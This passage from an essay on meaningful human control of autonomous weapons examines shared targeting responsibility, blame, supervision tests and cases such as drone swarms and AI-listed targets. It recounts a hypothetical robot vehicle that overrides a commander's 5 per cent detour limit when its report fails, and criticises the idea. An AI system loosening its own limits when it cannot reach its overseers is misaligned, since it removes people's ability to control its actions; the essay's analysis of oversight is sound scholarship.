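Pilots already drop bombs on targets they never see. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post by Ekelhof that draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, describes an F-16 pilot attacking a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Before take-off, intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander examine the compound, and somebody estimates the likely harm to civilians. The pilot receives the coordinates and flies to within range. The bomb's computer suggests when to release it, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot never looks at the compound or assesses whether the attack is lawful.

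Article 36 has said that pressing a button when a computer says to, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not control in any substantive sense. Ekelhof thinks this is the wrong test to apply to the pilot, because control is shared by everyone who chose the target, checked it and set the conditions. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) similarly concludes that autonomous weapons can be lawful in many situations if people keep making the critical decisions about when and how to use them.

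Ekelhof is right that looking only at the person who fires the weapon misses most of the human judgement. The F-16 case shows that this judgement can take place hours earlier and in another building, but somebody did examine that particular compound. The case does not show that a force can do without such judgement. When a drone searches 600 square kilometres for any radar of three types, nobody in the chain has judged the radar it finds. Amoroso and Tamburrini could accept most of what Ekelhof says about the F-16 and still object to the drone.

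In their case for command, Hepworth and colleagues also argue that direct control sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy useful and depends on radio links an enemy will attack. Direct control also fits poorly with the way armies already assign responsibility, which is through commanders. Supporters can add Santoro's point that people who set limits beforehand are calmer and more consistent than an operator under fire. Devitt's earlier version of the idea drew on medicine, suggesting that a commander could leave directives for a machine much as a patient can leave instructions for a time when they can no longer speak.

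They test their proposal on an invented example, in which an unarmed robot vehicle takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back if a detour will add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves this afterwards, and the soldier arrives in time for surgery.

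The vehicle overrode a limit at the one moment when nobody could object. Most people would want it to do so in this case, but the same behaviour in an armed drone would be alarming. If the drone attacked a target slightly outside its area because the message had failed, approval afterwards would come too late to help anyone in the building. Bunker's 2020 assessment gave "Yes and No" for several ratings of how well machines can follow the principles of mission command. Hepworth and colleagues raise these to "Yes", partly because of this story, but a story in which everything turns out well is weak evidence for the change.

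### The case that both are empty

Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts that people can exercise morally adequate control over such systems at all. People who work with computers tend to rely on quick, automatic judgements and to defer to the machine. They can't see how it reached its answer, and it often leaves them too little time, as with the Phalanx and SeaRAM ship defences, which finish within seconds. Schwarz quotes a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, that if a machine outpaces us "we may not know until too late, when to turn it off".

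Schwarz's deeper worry is moral. To be responsible for a killing, a person must understand the situation well enough to foresee what may happen and make the decision their own. Someone who chooses from a list on a screen may do neither, and may gradually lose the ability to do either. This applies to planners as much as operators, since both see the war through software. Schwarz still thinks meaningful human control is useful as a legal concept, because it guarantees some human involvement and counters the idea that full autonomy is inevitable.

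The neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra basata*, an April essay in the Italian edition of MIT Technology Review. He calls human intervention in an AI-driven war an illusion because we don't fully understand what goes on inside the systems. *Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply posted on LessWrong, recounts Maoz's argument that the real problem is an "intention gap" in what AI systems do, and that the debate over humans in the loop is a comforting distraction.

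The same reply, however, contains a good reason to doubt that people must understand the machine. It notes that anyone could have found open satellite images showing a sports field beside the school at Minab. A reviewer didn't need to know how the software worked to see that a naval base was unlikely to have a sports field. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Software may have to search a whole province to find a launcher, but a person can check the result by looking at one photograph. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief makes a related mistake when it says that reviewers lose much of their purpose unless they repeat the AI's work, which would defeat the purpose of using AI.

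Understanding how a system works matters when its results don't reveal its mistakes. Schwarz describes a neural network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Its makers had deliberately built in this fault to see whether people would notice, and most did once software highlighted the part of the picture the network had used. Better displays can therefore make a system less opaque. A commander can also learn a system's error rate by testing it, without knowing how it works. But the rate doesn't show which attack will be wrong, and it holds only in conditions like those of the test.

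Those who favour advance limits can also answer Schwarz that a staff with two days to decide how many civilian deaths to risk for a radar can deliberate much more than an officer with 20 seconds per target. If moral judgement takes time, people who have that time must do some of it in advance. Schwarz could fairly reply that the staff are deciding about a number and not about the family in the barn.

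War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, predicts that people in machine-speed systems will bundle decisions together, defer too much to the AI and change settings without permission, leaving them with an illusion of control at best. Accounts of hurried reviews in Gaza fit the first half of this prediction. The prediction is a serious objection to having people approve every strike, but a weaker one to limits that a commander set the day before.

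### Who takes the blame

In a car, the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person can protect a machine in the same way, by absorbing the blame when the whole system fails. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and was draining the cooling water. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generators, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed human error, although the managers had tolerated faulty filters and the designers had left out the gauge.

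In a similar case from air defence, an Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for the F-18 shootdown, although others had given him his training and launch settings. Punishing the nearest person for a system's failures teaches reviewers to approve what the system recommends. Amoroso and colleagues explain that an operator who rejects the software's advice will take the blame personally if that goes wrong, while one who follows bad advice can blame the AI.

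Ramos's case is different because he had the authority to hold fire and could have asked for another check. He took responsibility though he was not obviously at fault, which suggests that responsibility and fault should be kept separate. A commander can be answerable for a strike, and owe an explanation and an apology, without deserving punishment.

It is harder to say whether blame can fairly pass up the chain. A chain of responsibility always exists, as Hepworth and colleagues say, because somebody decided to deploy the weapon, but that doesn't mean anyone in the chain is guilty. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain that a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge. The commander can say that the software made a bizarre mistake, the engineer can say that nobody can test every battlefield, and the official who approved the weapon can say that it passed its tests. All of them may be telling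 the truth. The state could pay compensation without anyone having to prove fault, but Amoroso and Tamburrini object that payment doesn't condemn a crime the way a conviction does.

The philosopher Susanne Burri, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, thinks there is no responsibility gap if commanders use such weapons only where they can tell beforehand that the attacks will be permissible. A commander who uses them elsewhere is then to blame for the results. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that on a cluttered battlefield a commander often cannot tell this beforehand. But that ignorance isn't always an excuse. A commander who knows that the map may be out of date and sends the drones anyway has taken a risk, and armies can punish recklessness even where a war-crimes court would not convict.

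In the barn case, a fair division of blame depends on what each person knew and could have changed. The watch officer is at fault if someone reported the refugees and the officer did nothing. The commander is at fault if they launched the next pair of drones without having anyone recheck the map. An official who bought drones with an unreliable link to save money, against the testers' advice, shares the blame. So does an engineer who knew that the camera missed people and kept quiet. If none of this is true, the deaths may be nobody's crime, but the state should still compensate the families and explain what happened.

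A known error rate makes it easier to hold commanders responsible. Amoroso and colleagues argue that by using Lavender despite its error rate, Israel accepted the virtual certainty of attacking people it must not attack, which could make individuals criminally liable. The Israeli military disputes this account of how it used Lavender. The argument needs a limit, because it would otherwise cover almost any long campaign. A commander who sent out the radar-hunting drones every night for a month could also be nearly certain of at least one wrong attack. The Gaza allegation is worse because the error rate was high, the targets were people, often at home, and a longer check was feasible.

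### Five questions for a supervisor

Supervision protects people only if the supervisor has all of the following:

- information that would reveal a problem
- time to act before irreversible harm
- the authority to act
- a stop order that works
- the willingness to give it

If one is missing, the other four don't help. An officer with perfect information and a broken radio can only watch.

Most definitions of meaningful human control cover part of this. Hepworth and colleagues list four common elements: trained and informed operators, the means and time to step in, a predictable system, and clear accountability. None of these covers whether the operator is willing to step in, and accounts from real targeting cells suggest that this willingness is often missing.

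The answers depend on which harm the supervisor is supposed to prevent. In the earlier example of a force that made 42 strikes an hour, the alarm sounded after about 30 wrongful strikes. A supervisor with a working stop could prevent most of the later ones, but not the first 30. Control of this kind therefore lets some wrongful strikes through, and a commander should state beforehand how many. Thirty might be acceptable if they hit decoys and empty trucks, but if they hit homes, the force needs to check each strike in advance or work at a much slower pace.

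The scoring scheme for cyber weapons that Nayak and colleagues published in October 2026 covers some of the same ground.

| Their measure | Weight | Closest question in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | Information |
| Predict | 0.25 | Information |
| Override | 0.30 | A working stop, and partly authority |
| Time | 0.10 | Time |
| Audit | 0.10 | None; it helps with blame afterwards |

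Willingness doesn't appear at all. An operator whose superiors shout at anyone who presses the abort button could still earn full marks for override.

The weights are also hard to defend. Nayak and colleagues justify the weight on override by citing European AI law and Red Cross guidance, but they give no comparable reason for making time worth a third as much. They calculate the pass mark as

(1 − *w*) × π + *w* × (1 − 1/*R*),

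where *w* is the weight on override, π is the chance that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and *R* is the smallest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. With *w* = 0.30, π = 0.85 and *R* = 15, it comes to 0.875, which is low enough to pass the otherwise perfect weapon that leaves no time to abort. For wholly civilian targets the mark rises to 0.98, and the same weapon fails.

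Any weight above 0.125 on time would close that loophole. But if time had a weight of 0.20, taken from understanding, a weapon with only 0.4 for time and full marks elsewhere would still pass with a score of 0.88. Adding the scores lets good marks for understanding make up for a lack of time, so the lowest score would be a better guide than the total. The separate check of each measure that Nayak and colleagues require comes close to this, but it means the weights have little effect on the result. They call the weights illustrative. They also report that when three copies of a language model rescored the one imaginary system that had passed, all three failed it.

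### A ship, a list and a swarm

The five questions get very different answers in three cases.

| | Captain of a ship with automatic missile defence | Commander of a cell that approves AI-listed targets | Commander of a drone swarm that has lost its links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Good on the surrounding traffic, poor on a new contact | The list's error rate, if anyone measures it | Only the orders and the last reports |
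| Time | Minutes between attacks, seconds during one | As much as the commander allows | None that the commander can use |
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only on paper |
| Working stop | Yes for new shots, not always for missiles in flight | Yes, by withholding approval | Only limits already in the drones |
| Willingness | Probably, unless an attack seems imminent | Doubtful, if the officers' accounts from Gaza are right | Only as shown in those limits |

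The captain controls when and where the defences are on, but not the individual shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept such a system because a person can veto it, although they warn that supervision at superhuman speed leaves only the illusion of control. When the target is a fast missile, the veto gives only that illusion. The better argument for the arrangement is that the system fires at objects in a sector the captain knows, for a short period, and that the captain can narrow the sector. The arrangement works well on a stretch of sea with little air traffic. If an airliner strays into the automatic sector, the captain has as little control over that shot as Schwarz would expect, so the important decision is whether to use automatic fire near an air route at all.

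The shortage of time to review AI-listed targets is mostly artificial. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish a shortage that the situation imposes, as in a nuclear alert, from one that superiors create. They quote an Israeli source who said that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The reviewer at the screen then lacks information, time and any encouragement to refuse, while the commander has the information and time but possibly not the will. If the accounts are accurate, the commander had real control over the process and used it to approve targets quickly, so the commander is mainly to blame, not the person who spent 20 seconds on each name.

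The presence of a human is weak evidence that a force genuinely reviews its targets. Retired US admiral Mark Montgomery, quoted in The Innovator, said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with a human still in the loop. An article in The Cipher Brief compares such arrangements to a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained American government systems. Pentagon rules meant that Americans formally made each change, but they often didn't understand what they were entering. The article recommends that armed forces either slow down or narrow the system until the review is genuine, or admit that the machine decides and design the safeguards accordingly. For target lists of people in a city, only the first option is defensible, because a longer check is possible and mistakes are fatal.

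The swarm fails the test as soon as the links break. The commander still has the authority to stop the attack, and may want to, but cannot. The only control left is the limits set before launch on the area, the permitted targets and how long a drone may continue without contact. If ten armed drones lose contact and their permission lasts another 30 minutes, the commander should plan for up to ten attacks that nobody can prevent. That may be acceptable against warships far out at sea, but it is not acceptable over farmland where refugees are moving. A commander who expects jamming there should either shorten the permission to a few minutes or keep the drones on the ground. The drones should also never loosen their own limits when a message fails, as the vehicle in the story did.
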